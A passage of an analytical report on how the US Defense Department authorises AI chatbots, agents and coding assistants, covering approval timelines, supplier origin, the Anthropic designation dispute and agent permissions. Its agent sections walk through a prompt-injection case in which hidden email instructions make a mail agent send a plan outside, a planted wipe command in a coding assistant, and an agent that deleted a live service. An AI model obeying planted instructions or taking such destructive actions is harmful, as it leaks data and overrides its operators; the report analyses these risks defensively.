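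The Army did not have to accept the Air Force's decision. DoD policy encourages reciprocity, but a former technical adviser to the Air Force told the magazine that a network's owner can reject another organisation's ATO. The exception is when DoD's risk management committee has accepted a system's risk for the whole department, and no report on the dispute mentions such a decision for NIPRGPT. The adviser also said that some authorising officials had a reputation for being stricter than others, which gives project teams a reason to seek out more lenient ones.

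When the Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot, soldiers lost a tool that many of them used. Its replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, came weeks later and gave the Army a second platform to secure and pay for. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened. A central platform like GenAI.mil avoids most disputes of this kind because the services no longer have to accept each other's chatbots.

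### The push to deploy within 30 days

Hegseth's artificial intelligence strategy of 9 January 2026 was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that he issued together, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy sets a target of delivering new models within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International notes that this target is also meant to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that cannot meet it may lose the contract.

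The strategy also addresses the problem behind the NIPRGPT dispute. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth's instruction that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) should act as a "wartime CDAO" and work with the chief information officer to achieve "rapid [authority to operate] reciprocity". At the same time, the Department of War gave the military services 30 days to hand over up-to-date catalogues of their data and the means of accessing it. Faster approval and wider access to data each make mistakes in the other more harmful.

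Congress may write the target into law. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee text of May 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. Apart from a cross-reference, it is unrelated to section 1512 of the previous year's act. Later versions of the bill may differ.

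The framework would apply to central platforms that serve several parts of DoD, which describes GenAI.mil, and its objective would be deployment within 30 days of a model's public availability. The CDAO would have to set up:

- a standard process for bringing in suppliers and models;
- security testing, including adversarial testing and supply-chain checks;
- the means to deploy at several classification levels;
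- faster authorisation, through reuse of existing evidence, inherited controls and continuous monitoring;
- a register of each model's versions, performance and security status.

The 30 days are only an objective, and the bill sets no penalty for missing it. The CDAO would have to measure how long evaluation and authorisation take and report to Congress each year from 2027 to 2030. The bill also keeps existing law and policy on testing in force. It does not settle what should happen when those testing requirements conflict with the 30-day objective, for example when the required tests take 40 days.

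### Whether testing can go that fast

Security is one reason to approve models quickly. People who cannot get an approved tool tend to use an unapproved one. The agency responsible for DoD's industrial security and counterintelligence warned in June 2026 that such "shadow AI" could leak data, according to NOTUS. New models also tend to resist attacks better, as the comparison between two generations of Gemini suggested, so slow approval keeps weaker models in use. When suppliers release several models a year, an official who takes seven months may approve one that its maker has already replaced.

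There is also a military argument for faster approval. According to Military Times, DoD told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce an operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months. If that is typical, a half-year delay in approving such a tool is a real loss. But DoD was describing its own platform, and the published account does not cover the quality of the order.

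The opposing argument is that some evidence takes time to collect, however many people work on it. The table sorts the work for a new model on a platform that is already authorised.

| Work | Possible in 30 days? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing servers, accounts and logs | Yes | The evidence from the previous model still applies if the host is unchanged |
| Checking fingerprints and scanning files | Yes | Software does it in hours |
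| Replaying known attacks and fixed test questions | Yes | Automated tools can run thousands |
| Writing new attacks for this model | In part | It needs skilled people, and they are scarce |
| Learning what users type and which errors they miss | No | It needs weeks of real use |

The first three rows cover most of the RMF's requirements, so the 30-day target is less reckless than it sounds. ChatGPT took seven months because OpenAI was a new supplier on the platform and DISA and the NSA had to build and test an environment, so the next OpenAI model should be much quicker.

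But the quick rows also reveal the least about the model. An official under pressure to finish by day 30 will be tempted to drop the slow work, and the package will look nearly as complete without it. Some harm is also hard to reverse. DoD can withdraw a bad model in an afternoon, but one expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* pointed out that users cannot remove what they have put into the system.

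Thirty days therefore seems achievable for a chat window where users paste text and read answers, on a platform whose host is already authorised. It seems too short for a model that reads incoming mail, especially one that can also act on it. The authorising official can set a different timetable for each. The headquarters could give its staff the new model on day 30 for drafting and for summarising papers they upload themselves, and leave the mail connector on the old model until testers have spent some weeks writing attacks against the new one. An ATO with conditions already allows this. The owner would have to run two models in the meantime, and DoD would have to count the target as met when only the safer part of the system had changed.

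## Suppliers, model origin and contract terms

DISA assesses the security of a company's cloud, but the headquarters also relies on that company for the model, and more heavily than it relies on the maker of its word processor. An assessor cannot read a model's weights like code, and the supplier trained the model on its own premises with data the buyer never sees. The supplier also chose which requests the model should refuse, and might not disclose those choices.

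### What the supplier still controls after the sale

How much control the supplier keeps depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who usually runs the filters | Who decides when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's ordinary commercial service | The company | The company | The company |
| A model delivered into a government environment | DoD, its contractor or a cloud provider | DoD or its contractor | The company trains a new version, and DoD decides whether to use it |
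| Weights that anyone may download | The headquarters | The headquarters | The headquarters |

The best public description of the middle arrangement comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit over Anthropic's model Claude. An Anthropic executive stated, and the government did not rebut, that once the company has delivered a model to DoD or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which DoD and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it.

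The commercial arrangement leaves the customer more exposed. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The version for national security users had fewer restrictions.

Downloadable weights give the headquarters the most control, but it may have no contracted supplier to explain the model or repair a fault. Conventional software has supplier risks too. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, observed that many defence suppliers could add unwanted functions to an update without being detected.

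### What records of origin can establish

Good records can show which company trained a model, who owns that company and who has held the model file since. Neither these records nor a matching file fingerprint can rule out poisoned training data, which the supplier may not know about.

DoD's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such a clearance is evidence about a company's ownership, people and handling of secrets, but it is little guide to how the company's next model will behave.

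A model's origin can also be mixed. Developers often take another company's downloadable weights and train them further, or train a new model on text that an older one wrote. An American firm's model may therefore derive from a Chinese one. Further training changes the file's fingerprint, so a fingerprint check would not reveal the earlier model. Researchers can sometimes spot a close copy by comparing weights, but the buyer usually has to rely on the developer's word.

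### The ban on DeepSeek

A model's origin matters legally because Congress has barred DoD from using AI from certain developers. Section 1532 of the annual defence act, archived by AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, required DoD to remove such AI from its systems and devices by 17 January 2026, 30 days after enactment. The ban covers AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 per cent stake. Contractors may not use this AI in performing a DoD contract.

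The act does not ban all Chinese AI. The Secretary of Defense only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI that poses a national security risk and comes from other companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are under those countries' unmitigated influence, or are on certain US government lists. Any such guidance would also bind contractors. Without it, section 1532 would not stop a unit from running Alibaba's Qwen, although an authorising official could still refuse it. The Secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, operational military activities and mission-critical functions, so a red team could study DeepSeek's models under a waiver.

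Freshfields, a law firm, compares the section to the 2019 ban on telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei, and advises that contractors will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. This is harder for a model than for a router, which has a maker's label and a serial number. The act covers DeepSeek's AI and any "successor" that DeepSeek develops. It is unclear whether the act also covers a model that an American firm made by further training DeepSeek's weights, so a cautious contractor would assume that it does.

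### Section 1513 and the certification pause

Section 1513 of the same act orders the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that DoD acquires (full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, insider threats, monitoring and incident reporting. It covers a model's weights, source code and training data, and every firm that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under a DoD contract. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

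This would fill part of the gap in the evidence that reaches an authorising official. At present, the headquarters has to ask its supplier who could add to the training data, and may not get a useful answer. Under section 1513, the supplier could be contractually required to control and record who can add to that data. The framework is mainly about theft and tampering, so it would do less about a supplier's own decisions on what the model should refuse.

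The Secretary has to put the requirements into defence procurement rules "or take other similar action", after weighing the drawbacks of slowing AI development. As far as feasible, the framework must also build on DoD's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which DoD uses to check that contractors protect CUI on their own networks. The act sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that DoD owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC took years to come into force after an earlier defence act. DoD does not appear to have published a framework yet.

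DoD has suspended the part of CMMC that would have been most useful, its second phase, which would have required contractors that handle CUI to obtain assessments from independent firms from 10 November 2026. The suspension began on 13 July, along with a 60-day review. On 3 September DoD issued a class deviation, a department-wide departure from the procurement rules, telling contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes this as turning a pause into an enforceable rule. The first phase continues. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, assess themselves and affirm their compliance every year, according to Holland & Knight.

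DoD's main reason was cost. MeriTalk reports that DoD cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, added that "Compliance doesn't equal security". More than half of respondents to the review favoured a pause and some reform, while assessors worried about how they would show that contractors were following federal policy.

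The suspension leaves section 1513 in force but removes its most obvious means of enforcement. DoD can still write AI security requirements into contracts, but for now the supplier would assess its own compliance. Losing outside assessment matters more for a model than for an office network, because DoD can inspect a contractor's servers later but cannot reconstruct how someone handled training data two years ago. But CMMC's assessors gained their experience on office networks, and few of them could have judged a training process. If DoD replaces the programme, it could build AI requirements into the new one from the start.

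### Terms in current contracts

Until then, DoD's main hold over a supplier is the contract. Four kinds of term matter most for a language model.

The broadest contract term is "any lawful use". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required this language in every DoD contract for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a June 2026 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the government to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

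A second term forbids the supplier to train its models on government data, which the models might otherwise repeat to other customers. OpenAI has made such a promise about GenAI.mil, but DoD does not appear to have published the clause behind it or a standard clause for other suppliers. The clause matters more when the supplier hosts the model, because the headquarters must then rely on the supplier's word. A supplier that cannot see what users type, as with the delivered version of Claude, cannot train on it.

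A right to audit lets DoD or an outside firm check a supplier's assurances against its records, for example to see whether a customer's documents reached a training set. DoD does not appear to have published a standard audit clause for language models. A system owner negotiating one should ask for access to logs and training records as well as financial accounts.

The newest terms are the "unbiased AI" clauses that DoD issued in October 2026. They implement an executive order against "woke AI" and a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. MeriTalk reports that the clauses rest on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology. Contractors may have to supply the model's documentation, an acceptable use policy and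 a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, DoD may also ask about training, evaluations and content moderation. The guidance extends the requirements to subcontractors that help provide the AI.

If DoD sends written notice of an output that seems to break the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. DoD treats the clauses as material terms, so it can act against a contractor that does not make a required correction. DoD components may adapt the clauses' wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

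The headquarters could in theory use the truth-seeking clause against a supplier whose model keeps crediting decisions to the wrong colonel. But a single mistake would make a weak case, and the assistant could keep writing summaries for three weeks while the supplier prepared its response. The documentation may be more useful than the notices, because assessors usually lack information about how a supplier trained and moderated its model. The owner could add this information to the model's evidence in the security package.

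### How a designation differs from an authorisation

An official authorises one system based on evidence about that system, whereas a supply-chain risk designation applies to a company. The Secretary of Defense can make this designation even if none of the company's products has failed a test, and it can exclude those products from DoD purchases, whether the company sells directly or through another contractor.

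The government can authorise a model and later designate its supplier a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic. In June 2025 it authorised Claude at the highest FedRAMP level and for IL4 and IL5 data, and in July DoD signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

If the staff assistant had been running on Claude, its test results would have been the same on 4 March as on 2 March. But on 5 March DoD's chief information officer told components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. To comply, the owner would have had to choose another model, put it through Assess Only and check its summaries from scratch.

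### What each side argued

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD wanted a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. With no agreement by that date, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

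DoD argued that the armed forces, not a supplier, decide which lawful missions to carry out, and that a model that refused a task during an operation could lead to deaths. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, wrote that DoD would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited an Anthropic proposal that, by his account, would have required DoD to call the company in real time for an exception, and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. DoD also pointed to the CDC's refused requests. It later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued that the company might deliver a subverted new version. Joel Thayer, whose institute supported DoD in court, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but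 that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help DoD move to another supplier. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce on DoD's systems, and DoD could test every new version of Claude before using it. Anthropic also argued that the designation punished it for its public statements, and that it had no fair chance to respond beforehand.

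### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for challenges.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
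| Free speech claim | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation, only a contract dispute |
| Due process claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She found the stated reasons implausible, partly because Michael told Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. DoD also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The judge left DoD free to choose another supplier.

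The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for DoD. The law DoD relied on also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that wording, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that DoD could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

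Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the two laws are worded differently. Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same events.

The technical disagreement is narrower than the legal one. By the time of the rulings, nobody was still arguing that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. The remaining technical question was whether training might have left a refusal in the model that would appear at a bad moment. DoD's tests lower that risk but cannot exclude it, which supports the majority's concern. However, the same is true of every supplier's models, and DoD conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which supports Anthropic. DoD's remaining ground for singling out Anthropic was therefore how the company might use its control over training, given its stated limits and its behaviour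 in the negotiations. Authorising officials have no security control for assessing that.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support, arguing that DoD had announced its decision first and found the reasons afterwards. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

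National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that DoD had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website by 19 October. The law firm considers that step necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. A contractor building the staff assistant on Claude would be taking a considerable risk, even if every control in its security package had passed.

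## Authorising AI agents and coding assistants

The headquarters' staff assistant can read mail and papers but cannot send anything, so an attacker who hijacks it can do little more than mislead a user. Suppose the chief of staff wants it to answer routine requests for papers by itself. It would read each request, find the file and send a reply, and this permission to send would make it an agent.

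An AI agent's permissions matter more than the text it generates, because a hijacked agent may attempt anything but succeeds only where its accounts have access. The Department of Defense's Tailoring Guide includes "the actions being performed by the AI system" among the grounds for an authorising official's decision when a system owner departs from the standard controls.

### Borrowed authority

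An attacker who targets an agent doesn't need somebody's password, as an ordinary intruder would, and only has to put text where the agent will read it. For example, a stranger could email a major who uses the new agent, hiding instructions in the message to find the exercise plan and send it to an outside address. The stranger has no right to see the plan, but the major does, and the agent works with the major's rights. If the model follows the instructions (a prompt injection), every access check works as designed but the plan still leaks, because the file store receives a valid request from a valid account and the mail server accepts a message from an account that is allowed to send messages.

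Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for them. Conventional programs can have this problem too, and programmers usually fix it by making the program check who asked for each action. A language model cannot do this reliably because it receives the major's request and the stranger's email as one text.

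### Removing one permission at a time

The agent has permission to read mail, search the file store and send messages. The table shows which harms remain as the owner takes away each permission in turn, assuming that the model follows whatever instructions an attacker plants.

| Permissions | Files reach an outsider | Mail reaches an outsider | False message in the major's name | Misleading answer to the major |
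|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No sending | No | No | No | Yes |
| No file search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No mail reading | Only through a planted file | No | Only through a planted file | Only through a planted file |

Removing the agent's ability to send mail prevents the most harm, provided the host also strips outside images and links from the agent's answers. Removing file search protects the document store, but not the attachments already in the major's mailbox. Removing mail access stops strangers from reaching the model directly, but anyone who can add a document to the store can still reach it.

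An agent that answers requests for papers needs all three permissions, so the owner has to narrow them rather than remove one. The easiest way is to let the agent search only a folder of papers that the headquarters is willing to release. An attacker who hijacked it would then get little that they could not have obtained by asking.

Limiting recipients to colleagues inside the headquarters would stop most leaks to outsiders, but it would make the agent useless if the requests come from elsewhere. It would not prevent false messages to colleagues, who are more likely than strangers to act on a note from the major. If those colleagues have agents reading their mail, a message could also spread the planted instructions from one mailbox to the next.

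### What the assessor has to settle

The assessor should first establish whose identity the agent uses. If it logs in as a major, it can do only what the major can do, but that may include approving leave, and the logs will attribute its actions to the major. If the agent has its own account, the owner can limit that account to the task and tell the agent's actions apart from the major's. But if thirty people share the agent, its account needs access to all their files, and a lieutenant might use it to read a colonel's papers. The best arrangement gives the agent its own identity and ties each task to a named person, with access only where both have permission. This is harder to build, because every connected system has to recognise the two identities together.

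The next item is a list of the systems the agent can reach and whether it can read, change or delete data in each. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a DoD working group's guide for software teams, advises treating an agent's access like that of a service account, with least privilege, an explicit scope and regular reviews. The list should include outbound connections and any other agents it can call, since a second agent may have permissions that the first lacks.

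Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends logging prompts, model outputs and agent actions. The working group's guide adds the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction and the tool or resource used. The mail agent's log should also identify the messages and files that the agent read before it acted. Otherwise an investigator could see that the agent sent out a plan, but not which email caused it to do so.

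A scale of autonomy makes it easier to decide which actions need a person's approval. The working group uses six levels and assigns one to each task, not to the agent as a whole. The right-hand column below shows what each level means for the mail agent.

| Level | What the agent may do in software work | Equivalent for the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Point out which requests need an answer |
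| 1 | Draft text or code that a person applies | Draft a reply that the major copies and sends |
| 2 | Propose a complete change for approval | Prepare the reply and attachment for the major to approve |
| 3 | Run commands in a closed environment | Send messages to a test mailbox only |
| 4 | Submit finished work but not put it into use | Queue a day's replies for the major to release |
| 5 | Put changes into use alone | Send without asking |

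The working group does not recommend level 5 for most environments. Above IL2, it advises teams to stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their safeguards on their own kinds of data. On an IL5 cloud, the mail agent would therefore start by drafting replies for the major to send. The guide is advice for software teams, and the group is still revising the scale, but it is a reasonable starting point for an authorising official.

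Approval also becomes less effective with repetition. If the agent prepares 60 replies a day, the major might spend ten seconds on each at first, but will probably stop reading them after a few weeks without a mistake. The working group calls review "compliance theater" when people cannot keep up with the volume. Requiring approval only for messages that leave the headquarters or carry an attachment may work better, because the major would see fewer requests and have a reason to look at each.

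Someone must be able to stop the agent. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a reported case in which Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent, tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. Kiro did not need human permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Typing "stop" into the chat works only if the model complies. The dependable controls are in the host, where an administrator can disable the agent's account, cancel its queued work and restore changed files. Nobody can undo an email that an outsider has already read, so an agent that sends email could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes. The assessor can test these controls by running the agent and having the duty administrator shut it down.

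### Custom agents on GenAI.mil

The mail agent gets an assessor and an authorising official, but DoD personnel have built agents on GenAI.mil far faster than anyone could assess them one by one. Google added Agent Designer to the platform on 10 March 2026. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives drafting award submissions and breaking projects into checklists as example tasks.

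By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times. In July, the reported number of agents was still "more than 100,000". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, later put it at more than half a million. That figure comes from a supplier, but even 100,000 agents is far more than the ordinary authorisation process could handle.

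DoD has not published any requirement to review each agent, and the public evidence suggests that agents inherit the platform's authorisation. An official told Breaking Defense that the agents have an ATO at IL5, maintained through "a framework that defines clear operational boundaries", but did not describe the boundaries. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says users can share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". In the commercial product, owners can share agents with colleagues without an administrator's approval unless the administrator turns on a review step, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*. DoD does not appear to have disclosed which setting GenAI.mil uses. If review is turned on, the platform's administrator would review the agents, not an authorising official.

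The rules are stricter for a unit that builds outside GenAI.mil. A Marine Corps command needs approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information before it starts work on a separate generative AI tool, but a marine apparently does not need that approval to build an agent with much the same function on the platform.

Not authorising each agent separately is defensible when the agents only draft text. Nobody authorises each spreadsheet on an authorised laptop, even though some contain elaborate formulas and serious mistakes. The most popular agents draft staff papers such as after-action reports, which a person is supposed to check, and they sit near the bottom of the autonomy scale.

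Inheritance is weaker where an agent adds something the platform's assessors never saw. Its maker may upload a document that some users should not read. The maker may also move to another post and leave colleagues relying on an agent that nobody maintains, although administrators of Google Cloud's commercial product can transfer ownership. Connections to other systems are the greater concern. DoD's launch notice mentions "various data sources" but does not list them, so an outsider cannot tell whether any custom agent can read or send mail. If one can, the platform's approval is little guide to the safety of that combination of permissions.

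An authorisation also covers only the features that meet its conditions. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* warned customers in 2025 that some features could not be switched off, and that customers would use them at their own risk and make their environment non-compliant by doing so. The guidance predates Agent Designer's launch on GenAI.mil, and GenAI.mil's settings may differ. Still, an official who relies on inheritance should ask for the list of features it covers.

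Reviewing all 103,000 agents for an hour each would occupy about 50 people for a year, which is a small number for a department of three million people. But most of that effort would go into agents that people have used only a handful of times, and users would wait months for simple tools. A better rule would exempt agents that only draft from their maker's own material, and require review of any agent that can send, change or delete something, that connects to another system, or that has more than, say, 50 users.

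The rule should not be tied to Agent Designer either. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the military ChatGPT supports custom versions and Grok offers reusable playbooks, so users now have other ways to save and reuse their own instructions.

Such a rule would slow some valuable work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure comes from the head of the team that built it, and the article gives no error rate. But the team worked with the cyber officers who would use the agent and were well placed to notice mistakes. Most custom agents probably get no such scrutiny, and the people building them are under pressure. A senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil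 to create 100K agents* (2026) described staff as "pressurized to use" the platform.

In September 2026, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

### Coding assistants and the software instruction

A coding assistant can also be an agent. It may read a whole project, edit the files and run commands on the developer's computer to test the result, using the developer's own account. DoD has more specific rules for AI that writes software, set out in the Department of War instruction *Accelerated Mission Software*, in force since September 2026. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires human approval of critical changes, formally authorised tools and a record of the models used.

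AI-written code must pass the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write, and both safety-critical and security-critical functions need human approval. An AI tool qualifies for work on proprietary software only if the contract bars the supplier from sharing government data and prompts or using them to train outside models, and if DoD can audit and monitor how people use the tool. Teams keep the record of models with the software's other security evidence.

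Non-public code may go only into approved AI services on DoD systems. The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use, and components can apply for exceptions. Developers remain accountable for code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

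Programmers already assume that text strangers type into a web form is dangerous until a check shows otherwise. Treating AI-written code the same way is sensible because reviewers can run, test and scan it, so they can check it better than a summary. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, which hosts its own model, reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. That is one official's estimate, and it does not show how many faults remain in the other 30 per cent, but the reviewers are evidently not just approving whatever they receive.

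Deciding which functions are critical is harder. A seemingly harmless change to how a program handles dates can affect security if the login software uses those dates to expire old accounts. A team that wants to move quickly has an incentive to classify few functions as critical, because code outside that category does not explicitly need a human reviewer.

Code review also comes too late for harm that an assistant does while it is working. In July 2025, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with more than 964,000 installations. The instruction stayed in the public version for two days, and only a syntax error by the attacker prevented damage. Users reviewing their own projects' code would not have seen anything suspicious,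 because the damage would have come from commands that the assistant ran.

DoD's requirement for authorised tools helps, but an approved tool can still receive a corrupted update from its real supplier. The instruction's AI rules cover the code, the data and the choice of tool, but do not limit the commands an assistant may run. The working group's scale could provide such limits. At level 3, an assistant works in a closed environment, where a destructive command would destroy only a copy. At level 4, it can submit a change but not merge it into the main code. DoD also requires its components to authorise and monitor the automated pipelines that build and deliver software, so assessors could check in those pipelines that an assistant's account cannot approve its own work.

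The instruction may also apply to custom agents, since it covers "low/no-code platforms". For "each AI-enabled capability", it requires components to assess the risk, set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them. Read literally, this requirement would mean a separate benchmark for every award-writing agent on GenAI.mil. It appears among the rules for AI in software development, so DoD could reasonably apply it to the platform as a whole, but DoD has not publicly settled the question.

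DoD is also trying out agents on authorisation itself. Edwards reports a pilot that automates parts of the ATO process, which Stanley said can take up to two years. He argued that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that people now do by typing long documents. The rule on unverified input covers code, not security plans, but an assessor should treat a machine-written plan the same way, because a model can write a convincing account of how the host meets a control that nobody has tested.

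### Standards for agent identity and security

NIST launched a programme on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme and argues that existing frameworks were not built for the security and identity problems of autonomous systems. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April.

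The paper belongs to a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the project aims to explore ways to authenticate agents, define their permissions and enforce them. It may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents that work across several databases and services. The results would not be binding, although such frameworks often influence procurement rules. Neither effort appears to have produced a finished standard yet. NIST's planned control overlays for agents are also still to come, so an assessor in December 2026 has to build a test plan from general controls such as least privilege and from the working group's advice.

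A common standard would help most when agents cross organisational boundaries. If the mail agent requests a paper from another headquarters' file store, the store's owner needs to know that the request comes from an agent, which person it is acting for and what limits apply. Without an agreed format, the owner may see only an unfamiliar account name and have to choose between refusing all such requests and trusting them.

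Okta, which makes login software, advertises agent identities, a deactivation switch and audit logs that DoD customers can use inside their existing IL5 boundary, without having to defend a new authorisation boundary. This is a sales claim, and the authorising official still has to decide whether the agents that use the product change the risk of the system.

Even a perfect identity system would not solve the confused deputy problem. It would record that the major's agent, acting for the major, opened the exercise plan and sent it to a stranger, with permission for each step. An administrator could then disable that one agent instead of all of them, but the stranger would already have the plan. Limiting the agent to the folder of papers cleared for release would have prevented it from opening the plan.

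## Keeping an authorisation valid when the model changes

An ATO is based on evidence about one configuration of a system. For the headquarters' staff assistant, that configuration is one set of model weights, one system prompt, particular filter settings, the documents in the store at the time, and a mail connector that can read but not send. Any of these can change a week after the authorising official signs, and some will change without any action by the headquarters.

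DoD's general rule is that a system should get a new authorisation when its risk posture changes, and the authorising official decides whether it needs one. DoD does not publish a list of which changes to a language model count as changing its risk posture, so the last column below is only one sensible way to apply the rule.

| Change | Who sees it first | What to retest | Does the official decide again? |
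|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The owner, or the supplier if it hosts the model | Summary errors, filters, and attacks written for the new version | The official should see the results and choose |
| New system prompt | The owner | Fixed test questions and some planted instructions | Only if the assistant gets a new purpose or the results worsen |
| New filter settings | Whoever runs the filter | Both error rates | Yes, if more forbidden content gets through |
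| New documents | The people who add them | Access rights and a sample of summaries | Only for a new kind of information |
| New tools or permissions | The host's administrator | What a hijacked model could now do | Yes |

### Five kinds of change

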